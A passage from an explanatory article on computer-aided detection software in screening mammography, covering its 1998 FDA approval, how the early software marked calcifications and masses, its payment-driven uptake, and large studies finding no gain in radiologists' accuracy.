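# Computer-aided detection in mammography: what it shows about experts' reliance on advisory software

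## What is computer-aided detection, and what was it approved to do?

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, so that the person reading the image can take a second look at them. The term usually refers to programs that predate deep learning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first of these programs for sale in June 1998. Ten years later, radiologists were using CAD on about three quarters of screening mammograms among people covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Large studies then found no gain in accuracy. CAD is a useful case for studying how experts treat advice from a machine, because cancer registries eventually show which women had breast cancer, and researchers can check both the software's marks and the radiologists' decisions against those records.

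### Screening mammography and its vocabulary

A screening mammogram is a routine examination of a woman who has no symptoms. It normally consists of four images, two of each breast from different angles. A reader (a radiologist or, in some countries, another trained professional) examines the images and decides whether anything looks suspicious enough to recall the woman for further tests. These tests, which may be more images or a biopsy, show whether she has cancer. Most women who are recalled do not.

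Cancer is rare among women who attend screening. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covers 625,625 examinations of 323,973 American women. Of these examinations, about five per 1,000 were followed by a breast cancer diagnosis within a year, 3,159 cancers in all. At that rate, someone who reads 50 examinations a day will come to one from a woman with cancer every four days on average.

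In the United States, one reader usually interprets a mammogram alone, whereas many European programmes use double reading, in which two readers interpret each mammogram. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019), a review of how clinics adopted CAD, cites a survey of 257 US radiologists in which 72% did no double reading of screening mammograms, and an estimate that a single reader can miss 16% to 31% of detectable cancers. CAD's makers hoped to offer a cheaper alternative to a second human reader.

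This example uses invented counts for 10,000 women to show how researchers measure a reader's accuracy. Suppose the reader sorts each examination into one of three levels of suspicion and recalls only the women at the highest level.

| | Low suspicion | Some suspicion | High suspicion (recall) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 5 | 5 | 40 | 50 |
| Women without cancer | 7,960 | 995 | 995 | 9,950 |

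Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the reader judges positive, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whose mammogram the reader judges negative, here 8,955 out of 9,950, or 90%. Even at these rates, the reader recalls 1,035 women to find 40 cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. If doctors diagnose all ten missed cancers in that period, the interval cancer rate is one per 1,000 women.

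A reader can easily improve sensitivity or specificity at the expense of the other. If the same reader also recalled everyone in the middle column, sensitivity would rise to 90% and specificity would fall to 80%, although the reader would be no better at telling cancer from normal tissue. For this reason many studies report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the reader rated a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen woman without it, with a tie counting as half. A reader who guessed would score 0.5 and a perfect reader would score 1. The reader in the table scores about 0.89, whatever threshold they use for recall.

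Sensitivity depends on which cancers a study counts as missed, and studies of CAD have differed on this. Lehman and colleagues followed each woman for 12 months or until her next screening mammogram, whichever came first, and counted as missed only the cancers that doctors diagnosed in that window. Under this rule, a tumour that was visible on one year's film but that nobody noticed until the next screening round counts as a success for the second screen and not as a failure of the first. In the research behind CAD's approval, investigators looked for these tumours and counted them as failures. Readers with a sensitivity of 79% in a study that counts these tumours as failures may therefore be as good as readers with a sensitivity of 87% in a study that doesn't.

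### How the early software worked

In 1998 mammograms were sheets of film, so they had to be digitized before a computer could analyze them. The first product on the market, the M1000 ImageChecker from the Californian company R2 Technology, scanned each film with a laser, and a computer then searched the digital image for possible signs of cancer.

The program looked for two kinds of sign. Calcifications are tiny deposits of calcium that appear on a mammogram as bright specks, and a tight cluster of them can be an early sign of cancer. Masses are dense areas, sometimes with lines radiating from them. Hologic, the company that later sold ImageChecker, describes the method in *Understanding R2 ImageChecker 9.1* (2008), a manual for a later, fully digital version. The algorithm picks out dense regions and clusters of bright spots, and it marks structures that have some of the "generally accepted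 geometric characteristics" of calcifications or masses. Radiologists therefore already knew to look for these signs. The program also used some learning from examples. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reported that the original machine contained "neural net boards", hardware for an early form of the networks used in deep learning.

A normal breast contains many bright specks and dense patches, so a search of this kind finds far more candidates than cancers. The program ranks the candidates and shows the reader only those that pass a threshold. The 2008 version of ImageChecker offered three threshold settings. In Hologic's figures, the strictest marked 95% of cancers that showed as calcifications and 83% of those that showed as masses, with an average of one false mark per examination. The most permissive raised those rates to 97% and 90%, but doubled the false marks to two per examination.

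Finally, the reader saw a small, low-resolution copy of the mammogram, on a monitor or a paper printout, with symbols over the suspicious places. In later versions, a triangle marked calcifications and an asterisk marked a mass. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues on the risks and benefits of such tools, cites a study in which the M1000 averaged 2.06 marks per case. A rival product, MammoReader, put 1,099 marks on 300 consecutive screening examinations, or nearly four each. Even at two marks per examination, screening a thousand women produces about two thousand marks, and only about five of those women have cancer.

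The software could leave a cancer unmarked for several reasons. Hologic cautioned that its software did not compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, was less sensitive to masses wider than 2.5 centimetres, and could not detect skin thickening or a retracted nipple. Dense breast tissue hid tumours from the software, as it does from human readers. With film, a cancer could also lose its mark when the film was scanned again, because the software gave identical output for identical input but the scanner did not produce quite the same image twice. MammoReader's makers took 60 cancers that their system had marked and scanned the films six more times. For a given cancer on a given film, the result matched the original about 93% of the time.

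### The 1998 approval

R2 Technology applied for approval of the M1000 in December 1997, and the FDA approved it on 26 June 1998. The FDA's record, *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, describes a system that identifies regions of interest on routine screening mammograms and brings them to the radiologist's attention "after the initial reading has been completed", to help the radiologist in "minimizing observational oversights". The record also notes a reclassification in 2020.

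The first phrase means that the reader forms a judgment before looking at the software's output, which researchers call second-reader use. The FDA (1998) described the steps in a briefing for the press three days after the approval. The radiologist reviews the films in the usual way, switches on ImageChecker, looks at the highlighted areas on the monitors, and then rechecks those areas on the original films for anything missed.

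The second phrase limits the kind of error that the device could correct. The FDA estimated that for every 80 cancers routine American screening detected, it missed another 20 that were found later. In about half of those 20, the reader had overlooked signs of cancer on the film. In the other half, the signs were visible but looked benign. A mark can help with an oversight by directing the reader to a spot they had passed over, but it does little to help a reader who has already studied the spot and thought it harmless. Hologic's *ImageChecker D v8.1–8.3 User Manual* likewise calls the product "a detection aid, not an interpretative aid" and compares it to a spellchecker.

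The FDA based its decision on the manufacturer's clinical studies, which included more than 40,000 mammograms, and on the recommendation of an outside advisory panel. It publicized one main figure, that using the device had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 out of 100 cancers to almost 88.

### Where the figure of 88 came from

Read literally, the FDA's sentence describes an experiment in which radiologists found 80 cancers without the software and 88 with it, but the main published evidence was of a different kind. According to Alberdi and colleagues, the application's supporters drew on work by the radiologist Linda Warren Burhenne and her co-workers, which appeared in full two years later.

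Burhenne and colleagues (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, collected the mammograms of 1,083 women whose cancers were found at screening in 13 facilities. For 427 of these women, they could also obtain the previous screening mammogram, from which nobody had diagnosed the cancer. The cancer was visible in hindsight on 286 of the 427 earlier films. Because a cancer is easier to see in hindsight, panels of radiologists then reviewed the films without knowing where the cancer was or whether there was one, and judged that 115 of them had warranted a recall. When the researchers ran the CAD system on all the films, it correctly marked 89 of these 115 missed cancers, or 77%.

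The paper uses the same counts to calculate the original readers' sensitivity. They detected 427 cancers and missed 115, a sensitivity of 79% (427 out of 542). The 115 women whose cancers were missed are counted twice, once as misses at the earlier screen and once as detections at the later one. The paper concludes that CAD "could have potentially helped" to cut the misses by 77%.

The FDA did not show how it calculated its figure of 88, but its own estimates and this 77% give nearly the same result. Of every 100 cancers, readers find 80 and miss 20, half of them through oversight. If the software marks 77% of those 10 overlooked cancers and the reader responds to each of those marks, the total found rises by 7.7, to 87.7.

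It helps to write the reasoning out in general form:

sensitivity with CAD = s + (1 − s) × m × a − l

Here s is the reader's sensitivity without help, m is the share of missed cancers that the software marks, a is the share of those marks on which the reader acts, and l is the share of all cancers that the reader would have found alone but misses when the software is present. The reconstruction of the FDA's figure sets s at 0.80, m at 0.77, a at 0.5 and l at zero, which gives a sensitivity of 88%. Burhenne and colleagues thought the software could cut misses by 77%, which assumes that a is 1 and would raise sensitivity from 79% to 95%. R2's chairman, Bob Wong, told the optics society SPIE in *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* that physicians missed about 20% of detectable cancers and that the software could recover about 80% of those, which would bring sensitivity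 to 96%. Almost all of the difference between these results comes from a, the reader's response to a correct mark, which none of the calculations measured.

None of them measured l either. All three set it at zero, and the case for CAD rested on this assumption that the absence of a mark would never cause a reader to miss a cancer. If readers follow the instructions exactly, the assumption almost has to hold. They finish their own reading and decide whom to recall before they consult the marks, which they can use only to add recalls. The assumption fails if a reader searches less carefully because the software will search too, or dismisses a doubtful shadow because it has no mark. Even small failures would matter. If readers acted on only one in ten of the marks on cancers they had missed, they would gain about 1.5 cancers in every hundred. A reader who then missed two of the eighty they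 would otherwise have found would detect fewer cancers with the software than without it.

Burhenne and colleagues measured the recall rates of 14 radiologists in working clinics before and after the system was introduced. The rate was 8.3% before and 7.6% after, with no statistically significant increase. This was reassuring about false alarms, but the lower rate is slightly odd because the device, used as directed, can only add recalls. Comparing two periods also cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes in the clinics.

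The evidence for MammoReader, which the FDA approved in January 2002, shows the same method in more detail. *SECOND LOOK (P010038)*, the consultancy Innolitics' copy of the FDA's summary of the data, covers two studies. In the first, three radiologists reviewed each of 327 cancer cases, using the woman's current and earlier mammograms and the reports. They judged whether the lesion was already visible on the earlier film and would have justified a recall if something had drawn their attention to it. The company weighted each case by the fraction who answered yes, which gave 109 cases with an actionable lesion. The software had marked 75 of them. This was the basis for the claim that 23% of the women (75 of 327) could have had their cancer discovered earlier, by an average of 14 months. The FDA remarked that the percentage "may be overestimated" because these radiologists, unlike the panels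 in the ImageChecker study, knew where the cancer was.

The software had marked 74% of the lesions that all three radiologists found actionable, compared with 46% of those that only one found actionable. It was therefore weakest on the subtle lesions, for which a reader would most want help.

In the second study, ten radiologists read 300 consecutive screening examinations, each reading half with MammoReader and half without. The recall rate was 15.1% without the software and 18.1% with it. At the usual rate, 300 consecutive screening examinations would contain only one or two cancers, so the study could show how the marks affected recalls but almost nothing about how they affected detection. The first study included hundreds of cancers, but no reader used the marks to make a real decision.

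The FDA accepted this division of labour because it accepted the assumption behind it. It wrote that the callback rate "is necessarily increased", since the device only alerts the radiologist to additional areas, and that the device was "specifically intended not to change a mammographer's decision to work up a lesion" after the unaided review. It listed no direct risks to health. The indirect risks were that the software might leave an actionable region unmarked or mark a harmless one, and the FDA relied on a warning and directions for use to address both. Hologic's 2008 manual, for example, warns that a user "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" because the software has failed to mark it, but it was up to each reader to follow that instruction.

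The claims on the label changed over the next few years. An FDA record of February 2002, *Analyzer, Medical Image*, withdraws a claim that ImageChecker could lead to early detection of an additional 30,500 breast cancers for every 100,000 detected by screening. The replacement claim was earlier detection of "up to 23.4%" of the cancers found by screening, and it applied only to women who had had a previous screening mammogram 9 to 24 months before. By October, AuntMinnie's *R2 beefs up software, workflow capabilities* (2002) reported another approved claim, that the product reduced missed cancers by at least 33.6%. The earlier percentages were based on cancers that screening found and this one on cancers that it missed, so a clinic could not have compared them to see whether the product was improving. It also could not have used any of them to predict how many more cancers its own radiologists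 would find the next year.

### Uptake and payment

Few clinics bought the machine at first. Diagnostic Imaging reported a list price of $179,500. It also quoted Edward Sickles, chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, who considered the machine "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist". In 2001, three years after the approval, American radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms.

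Congress then required Medicare to cover CAD, and in 2002 Medicare raised the amount it paid for it. By 2008, according to Lehman and colleagues, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Masud and colleagues put the share at 81% in private offices and 70% in hospitals. In the registries of the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a research network that pools records from several parts of the country, digital mammograms read with CAD rose from 5% of all screening mammograms in 2003 to 83% in 2012. Part of that rise reflects the switch from film to digital images, which removed the need for a scanner and made the software much easier to add.

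Payment seems to explain this growth better than radiologists' belief in CAD does. In the survey of 257 radiologists that Masud and colleagues describe, 74% believed that double reading by a colleague improved cancer detection, and 55% believed that CAD did. Yet more than three quarters of the respondents used CAD for at least some screening mammograms, while 72% did no double reading. Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD, and many private insurers paid more than $20, but a second reading took up a radiologist's time and earned no fee.

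Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD fees for screening mammograms in the United States came to more than $400 million a year. By their figures, Americans had about 38.8 million mammograms a year, some 80% of them for screening. If radiologists read 83% of those with CAD, they used it nearly 26 million times a year, and an average fee of $15 or $16 per use would produce that total.

Lehman and colleagues found no benefit from CAD and argued in 2015 that insurers had no reason to keep paying extra for it. In a commentary published alongside their paper, Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, wrote that "Congress should rescind Medicare coverage of CAD use," as quoted in The Hospitalist's *Computer-aided detection fails to improve mammographic accuracy* (2015). He also wanted society to hold off on broad investment in new medical technologies until large studies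 had proved their benefit in ordinary practice. Clinics kept using the software. In telephone surveys of digital mammography practices that Masud and colleagues cite, 91.4% used CAD in 2008 and 92.3% in 2016.

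## Did computer-aided detection make screening more accurate in routine practice?

The largest studies found that CAD did not make American screening more accurate, although an early study in Texas had strongly suggested that it did. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Two quantities in the formula for sensitivity with CAD were still unknown. One was a, how often readers act on a correct mark, and the other was l, how many cancers they miss with the software that they would have found without it. Some study designs measure only the gain that depends on a, while others measure the gain and the loss together but cannot separate them.

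### The same reader before and after seeing the marks

In 2001, Freer and Ulissey, two Texas radiologists, published what was then the largest clinical study of CAD. They used sequential reading, in which a radiologist records a decision about a mammogram, looks at the software's marks, and immediately records a second decision. Over a year they screened 12,860 women. After looking at the marks, they recalled 7.7% of the women instead of 6.5% and found 19.5% more cancers. The share of biopsies that turned out to be cancer stayed at 38%. According to CancerNetwork, Freer told a radiology conference that no other new technology had "increased our detection rate by 20% at one time".

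The percentages rest on 49 cancers. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, the radiologists found 41 of these unaided and the software marked 40. So 32 cancers were both marked and found unaided, nine were found unaided but not marked, and eight were found only because of a mark. Finding those eight took about 150 additional recalls, or 19 per cancer. That is a reasonable rate, since the radiologists in the 2015 study by Lehman and colleagues recalled about 23 women for every cancer they found. But because eight is a small number, the true gain could have been anywhere from about 8% to 38%, by the usual calculation for small counts.

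In sequential reading, the same radiologist judges the same woman's film before and after seeing the computer's marks, so differences between clinics or patients cannot explain a change in the decision. The method's weakness is that the radiologist knows, when making the first decision, that the marks are coming.

Suppose that a radiologist would find 80 of every 100 cancers without CAD. Knowing that the software will mark the images afterwards, they search a little less thoroughly and find 75 on the first pass, then four more after seeing the marks. The researchers would report that CAD increased detection by 5%, from 75 to 79, when the radiologist found one fewer cancer than they would have without it. Because radiologists may add a recall after seeing the marks but may not cancel one, the second total cannot be lower than the first. The comparison could also understate CAD's benefit, if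 radiologists search harder than usual on the first reading because they know that researchers will check it.

Morton, Whaley and colleagues, in *Screening mammograms*, applied the same procedure to a larger sample of 21,349 examinations. The larger sample does not solve the problem, because their first readings also came from radiologists who expected to see the software's marks.

### One practice before and after it adopted CAD

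Comparing periods before and after CAD was introduced avoids this problem, because radiologists in the earlier period had no software to rely on. If CAD makes radiologists less careful, the later figures will include any resulting loss of accuracy.

David Gur of the University of Pittsburgh and his colleagues published such a comparison in 2004. The 24 radiologists in their academic practice read 56,432 screening mammograms without CAD and 59,139 with it. They found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 examinations without CAD and 3.55 with it, and recalled 11.4% of the women in both cases. Among the seven radiologists who read the most mammograms, detection fell from 3.61 to 3.49 per 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The whole practice found only about 200 cancers in each group, so the margin of error for its change in detection ran from an 11% fall to a 19% rise. Gur's data only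 just exclude a gain as large as Freer and Ulissey's, and are compatible with a gain half that size.

When women are screened every year or two, a flat detection rate can also hide a real benefit, unless researchers count missed cancers or record how advanced the tumours were. A better method finds more cancers in its first year, because it picks up some that would otherwise have been found at the next screen. That leaves fewer to find next time, so the detection rate drifts back towards its old level even though doctors are now catching cancers earlier.

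Matthew Gromet, head of breast imaging at Charlotte Radiology in North Carolina, did count missed cancers, and CAD's defenders welcomed his results. Two radiologists had read each mammogram at his practice until 2003, when it switched to one reader with CAD. His study covers 231,221 examinations by the same nine radiologists. Yee (2008), in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, gives these figures:

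| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two readers | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 |
| After the second reader | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 |
| One reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |

Sensitivity was nine percentage points higher with CAD than for the first of two readers, but the detection rate was almost the same. Dividing the detection rate by the sensitivity gives the rate of all cancers Gromet counted, whether found or missed. That rate was 5.06 per 1,000 in the double-reading period and 4.65 in the CAD period, and this difference accounts for most of the apparent improvement in sensitivity.

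There may have been fewer cancers in the later period, but the way of finding misses had also changed. With double reading, the second reader immediately found about 0.34 cancers per 1,000 that the first reader had missed, and these counted against the first reader. A reader working alone with CAD has no colleague to find such misses, so they count only if a doctor diagnoses the cancer before the follow-up period ends. If the total had stayed at 5.06 cancers per 1,000, a detection rate of 4.20 would have meant a sensitivity of 83%, less than two points above the first reader's. The way researchers count misses matters enough that Levman (2013) wrote a meta-analysis about how CAD screening trials measure sensitivity.

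Gromet's study also lacks a radiologist who reads entirely alone. The first of two readers knows that a colleague will check the films, and may relax for the same reason as a radiologist who expects CAD marks. His figures are more useful for judging CAD as a replacement for the second reader. One reader with CAD found fewer cancers than two readers, 4.20 per 1,000 against 4.46, and recalled fewer women.

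### Clinics that adopted CAD and clinics that did not

When researchers follow a single practice, anything else that changes there at the same time can pass for an effect of the software. Joshua Fenton and his colleagues reduced this risk by following many clinics, some of which adopted CAD and some of which did not. Their first study appeared in 2007, and Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, recorded how the field received it. It covers 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD, and their results changed as follows:

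| Seven adopting facilities | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 examinations | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The fall in specificity and the 19.7% rise in biopsies were far too large to be due to chance, but the rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant. The seven facilities recalled a smaller share of women than the other 36 (11.2%) before they adopted CAD and a larger share afterwards, so a drift towards the average could not alone explain the increase.

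A rough check suggests that these seven facilities had only traded specificity for sensitivity. In the simplest textbook model, the reader's level of suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for women with cancer and one for women without. Under that model, the AUC works out to 0.936 before CAD and 0.934 with it. The radiologists had become more willing to recall women, but they were about as good as before at telling cancer from normal tissue.

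Fenton's team reported lower accuracy with CAD, an AUC of 0.871 against 0.919 without it. Their calculation uses the radiologists' full scale of suspicion, so it could detect a decline that my two-point check would miss.

It also adjusts for differences among the women and the radiologists. But it compares the seven adopting facilities with the 36 others, so it is reliable only if the adjustment accounted for every important difference between them. The change within the seven facilities is better evidence.

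Critics objected that the CAD period included only 156 women with cancer, which left the sensitivity with CAD uncertain, between 77% and 89%. The researchers themselves estimated that measuring the effect on sensitivity well would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD. Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in Rochester, New York, told Ridley that the radiologists using CAD had less experience with mammography and that their patients had a lower risk of cancer. These differences weaken the comparison between the two groups of facilities, but not the before-and-after comparison within the seven, where patients and radiologists changed little.

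The radiologists were also new to the software. Yee put their average at 821 examinations read with CAD, compared with 13,201 for Gromet's radiologists. Fenton replied that the facilities had used it for an average of 18 months, that leaving out the first three months made no substantive difference, and that the effects did not fade with time.

The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a benefit. Ductal carcinoma in situ, a growth of abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, often shows up as calcifications, which the software was good at marking. With CAD, these growths rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers found. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued that most of them would become invasive, so finding more of them was progress towards earlier diagnosis. Fenton answered that many might grow too slowly ever to cause the woman problems,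 or that a later mammogram would still catch them at an early invasive stage. If Fenton is right, some of the additional diagnoses exposed women to treatment without any benefit.

*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, published by Fenton's group in 2011, answered some of the objections. It covers more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities between 1998 and 2006. This time 25 facilities adopted CAD, and the women screened with it had 1,013 cancers, according to NEJM Clinician. Specificity at the adopting facilities fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, so the large increase in false alarms in the first study was not typical. Better software or more practised readers may explain the difference.

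Sensitivity again showed no clear change. The odds that a woman with cancer had a positive mammogram were 1.06 times as high with CAD as without, with a margin of error from 0.84 to 1.33. For invasive cancer alone, the ratio was 0.96.

This study also tested whether cancers were being diagnosed earlier with CAD, even though the detection rate had not risen. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) reports that invasive tumours averaged 18.6 millimetres across before CAD and 19.4 with it, and that the share that had not reached the lymph nodes was 73% before and 74% after. Neither difference was significant. The detection rate fell from 3.6 to 3.2 per 1,000, but sensitivity did not fall, so the decline was probably due to there being fewer cancers to find rather than to CAD causing misses.

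In *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, Yee reported that Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, objected that the data were old and the software had since improved. Others blamed radiologists for misusing the marks. Fenton himself thought doctors in daily practice might follow the instructions less strictly than doctors in a trial. That might explain why CAD did not help, but a study of routine practice is meant to include such habits.

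Fenton's third study produced a result in CAD's favour. *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (2012) covers 409,459 mammograms of Medicare enrollees aged 67 to 89, taken as CAD use rose from 3.6% to 60.5%. Women screened with CAD were more likely to be diagnosed with in-situ cancer (odds ratio 1.17) and equally likely to be diagnosed with invasive cancer (1.00). But their invasive cancers were more often at one of the two earlier stages (1.27, margin of error 1.14 to 1.41). Among women without cancer, CAD was associated with more follow-up mammograms (1.28) and more biopsies (1.10).

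The finding on stage is the best evidence for CAD from routine American practice, but it conflicts with the 2011 study, which found that tumours were no less advanced with CAD. The finding may reflect a real benefit for older women, but it may also reflect other differences between the clinics that bought CAD and those that did not. The paper that reported it lists unmeasured differences and short follow-up among its limitations.

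### Digital mammograms, and radiologists who read both ways

By 2015, the remaining hope was that CAD would help experienced users reading digital images. Lehman and colleagues tested this with 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009, using CAD for about four fifths of them.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| **All radiologists** | | |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
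| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| In-situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| **The 107 who read both ways** | | |
| Sensitivity | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Among these measures, the only significant difference for the full group was that more in-situ cancer was detected with CAD. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience with the software does not explain them. After adjustment, the odds ratio for sensitivity was 0.81, with a confidence interval of 0.60 to 1.10. Given a sensitivity of 87.3% without CAD, that interval corresponds to anything from a loss of about seven percentage points to a gain of about one, compared with the eight-point gain the FDA had publicized.

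The result for the 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD is more alarming. Their sensitivity was 89.6% without CAD and 83.3% with it (odds ratio 0.53, margin of error 0.29 to 0.97). If CAD caused this drop, it does harm that was assumed not to occur when it was approved. In a statement from the Group Health Research Institute, *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015), Lehman suggested that radiologists may depend too much on the software and ignore suspicious lesions that it leaves unmarked. Laboratory experiments with unmarked cancers make this plausible. The paper itself, however, calls the result a subgroup finding that readers should interpret with caution.

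One reason for caution is that these radiologists read few cancers without CAD. They read 337,572 examinations with CAD but only 45,990 without it. At the study's usual cancer rate, the smaller group would contain about 230 cancers. The radiologists would have missed about 24 of them at their sensitivity of 89.6% without CAD, and about 38 at the 83.3% they achieved with it, so the result depends on a difference of about 14 cancers.

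Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, but not differences between the places where they worked. Lehman and colleagues explain that these radiologists practised at some sites with CAD and at others without it, so any difference between the sites could look like an effect of the software. In the full sample, 83% of the examinations read with CAD were of white women and 7% were of Asian or Pacific Islander women, compared with 49% and 34% of those read without CAD. 2 Minute Medicine noted that this imbalance may be a sign of other, hidden differences.

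The published counts allow a partial test of three possible explanations. The first is the time between screens. Women screened without CAD had more often gone two years or longer since their last mammogram, which gives a tumour more time to grow and become easier to see. If the women screened with CAD had had the same mix of intervals as those screened without it, sensitivity with CAD in the full sample would have been about 0.8 of a percentage point higher. This effect is modest, and the analysis of the 107 radiologists already adjusts for the time between screens.

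Breast density is harder to rule out, because it was not recorded for 40% of the examinations read without CAD and 14% of those read with it. Even among women with almost entirely fatty breasts, whose cancers are easiest to see, sensitivity with CAD was only about 90%. Density could therefore explain the whole gap only if nearly all the women whose examinations were read without CAD had such breasts, which is unlikely.

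Incomplete follow-up is a more serious possibility. If the sites without CAD lost track of slightly more women who were later diagnosed with cancer elsewhere, each lost diagnosis would remove a miss from the count, and about 14 would be enough to produce the gap. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but the number is small enough that it could have. The slightly stricter recall with CAD explains little of the gap, only about 1.5 of the 6.3 points on the bell-curve model.

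Differences between sites could therefore explain the result, although the two most obvious ones, screening intervals and breast density, probably do not. The finding is a reason for concern that CAD may cause radiologists to miss cancers, but it can't be used to measure how many.

### One reader with CAD against two readers

The one large randomised trial, CADET II, took place in England, where double reading is standard. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2008) tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. The trial randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28, so for almost all the women it compared the two methods on the same films.

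Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that a single reader with CAD could be an alternative to double reading.

The trial did not measure how much CAD helps a single reader, because it had no group in which one reader worked without CAD. Its result therefore does not necessarily contradict the American studies. Since one reader with CAD matched two readers, CAD's contribution depends on how much the second reader added. In Gromet's practice, the second reader raised detection by about 8%. If the same was true in England, a reader working alone would have found about 184 of the 227 cancers, and CAD would have added 14. If the second English reader added almost nothing, CAD also added almost nothing.

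The near-tie is also less precise than it looks. Both methods found at least 170 of the same cancers, so at most 57 were found by only one method. If there were 57, chance could shift the difference between the methods by about 15 cancers in either direction, which is as many as the second reader added in this example.

CAD may still have helped the English readers more than the Americans. The English readers recalled fewer than 4% of women, whereas American radiologists recalled around 9%. Readers who recall so few women may dismiss more cancers that look doubtful, and a CAD mark could prompt them to recall some of those women. They also worked under a trial protocol, which probably made them use the marks more carefully. The trial is therefore good evidence that CAD could replace a second reader under those conditions, but it does not show that adding CAD to an American radiologist's usual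 reading would find more cancers.

### What the studies establish together

| Study | Comparison | Cancer detection | False alarms | Can it reveal cancers lost through reliance on CAD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freer and Ulissey | Same reader before and after seeing marks | 19.5% more cancers | Recall 6.5% to 7.7% | No |
| Gur | One practice without and with CAD | 3.49 to 3.55 per 1,000 | Recall unchanged at 11.4% | Yes, in the total |
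| Gromet | First of two readers, then one reader with CAD | 4.12 to 4.20 per 1,000 | Recall 10.2% to 10.6% | Partly, since the first reader also had a backup |
| Fenton 2007 | Seven adopting facilities, with 36 others | Sensitivity 80.4% to 84.0%, not significant | Specificity 90.2% to 87.2% | Yes, in the total |
| Fenton 2011 | 25 adopting facilities, with 65 others | No clear change in sensitivity | Specificity 91.9% to 91.4% | Yes, in the total |
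| Lehman and colleagues | Digital examinations without and with CAD | Sensitivity 87.3% and 85.3%, not significant | Specificity 91.4% and 91.6% | Yes, in the total |
| Gilbert | Two readers against one with CAD | 199 and 198 of 227 cancers | Recall 3.4% and 3.9% | Only relative to two readers |

Paul Taylor and Henry Potts pooled ten studies in a 2008 meta-analysis. Lehman and colleagues summarize it as finding that CAD significantly increased recalls without significantly improving cancer detection. A review from the ECRI Institute, a nonprofit research agency, sounded more favourable. Its author, Meredith Noble, told the Spokane Journal of Business that with CAD "you do catch some cases" that a single radiologist would have missed. Both conclusions can be true, because CAD helped find eight cancers in Freer and Ulissey's study and no doubt others elsewhere, but in routine practice these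 extra detections did not add up to a measurable gain.

The evidence against a large benefit is strong, because the American studies of routine practice agree despite having different weaknesses. Gur studied a single practice, Fenton followed clinics as they adopted the software, and Lehman and colleagues studied digital images read by experienced users. None of them found a significant rise in sensitivity or in the overall detection rate. The evidence that CAD did net harm to detection is much weaker, and comes mainly from the 107 radiologists. These studies also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, a measurement that Ferris Hall, a Boston radiologist, had called for in an editorial on Fenton's first study.

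A net effect near zero can arise in two ways. Radiologists may have ignored nearly all the useful marks, so that a and l were both close to zero. Or the marks may have helped them find some cancers while reliance on the software made them miss about as many others. In the first case, CAD was mostly a waste of money. In the second, some women were diagnosed early because of the software and others had a cancer missed because of it. Totals from routine practice cannot distinguish between the two. Researchers need to know, for each cancer, whether the software marked it and what the reader would have decided alone.

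## Why did correct marks so rarely change a decision?

Marks on cancers that the reader had missed were very rare, and they looked like the thousands of false marks. The reconstruction of the FDA's figure assumed that readers would act on half of these useful marks (the share a in the formula for sensitivity with CAD). In the experiments that allow an estimate, the share was lower, about 30% in one and under 10% in another.

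### One useful mark in thousands

The most optimistic view of CAD, according to Lehman and colleagues, was that it raised sensitivity by 20%. Out of 1,000 women, a reader working alone finds four or five with cancer, so a 20% gain means one more. On the same 1,000 mammograms, the software would place between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. About one mark in every 2,000 to 4,000 would therefore be on the extra cancer. Someone who reads 50 examinations a day would see such a mark about once a month.

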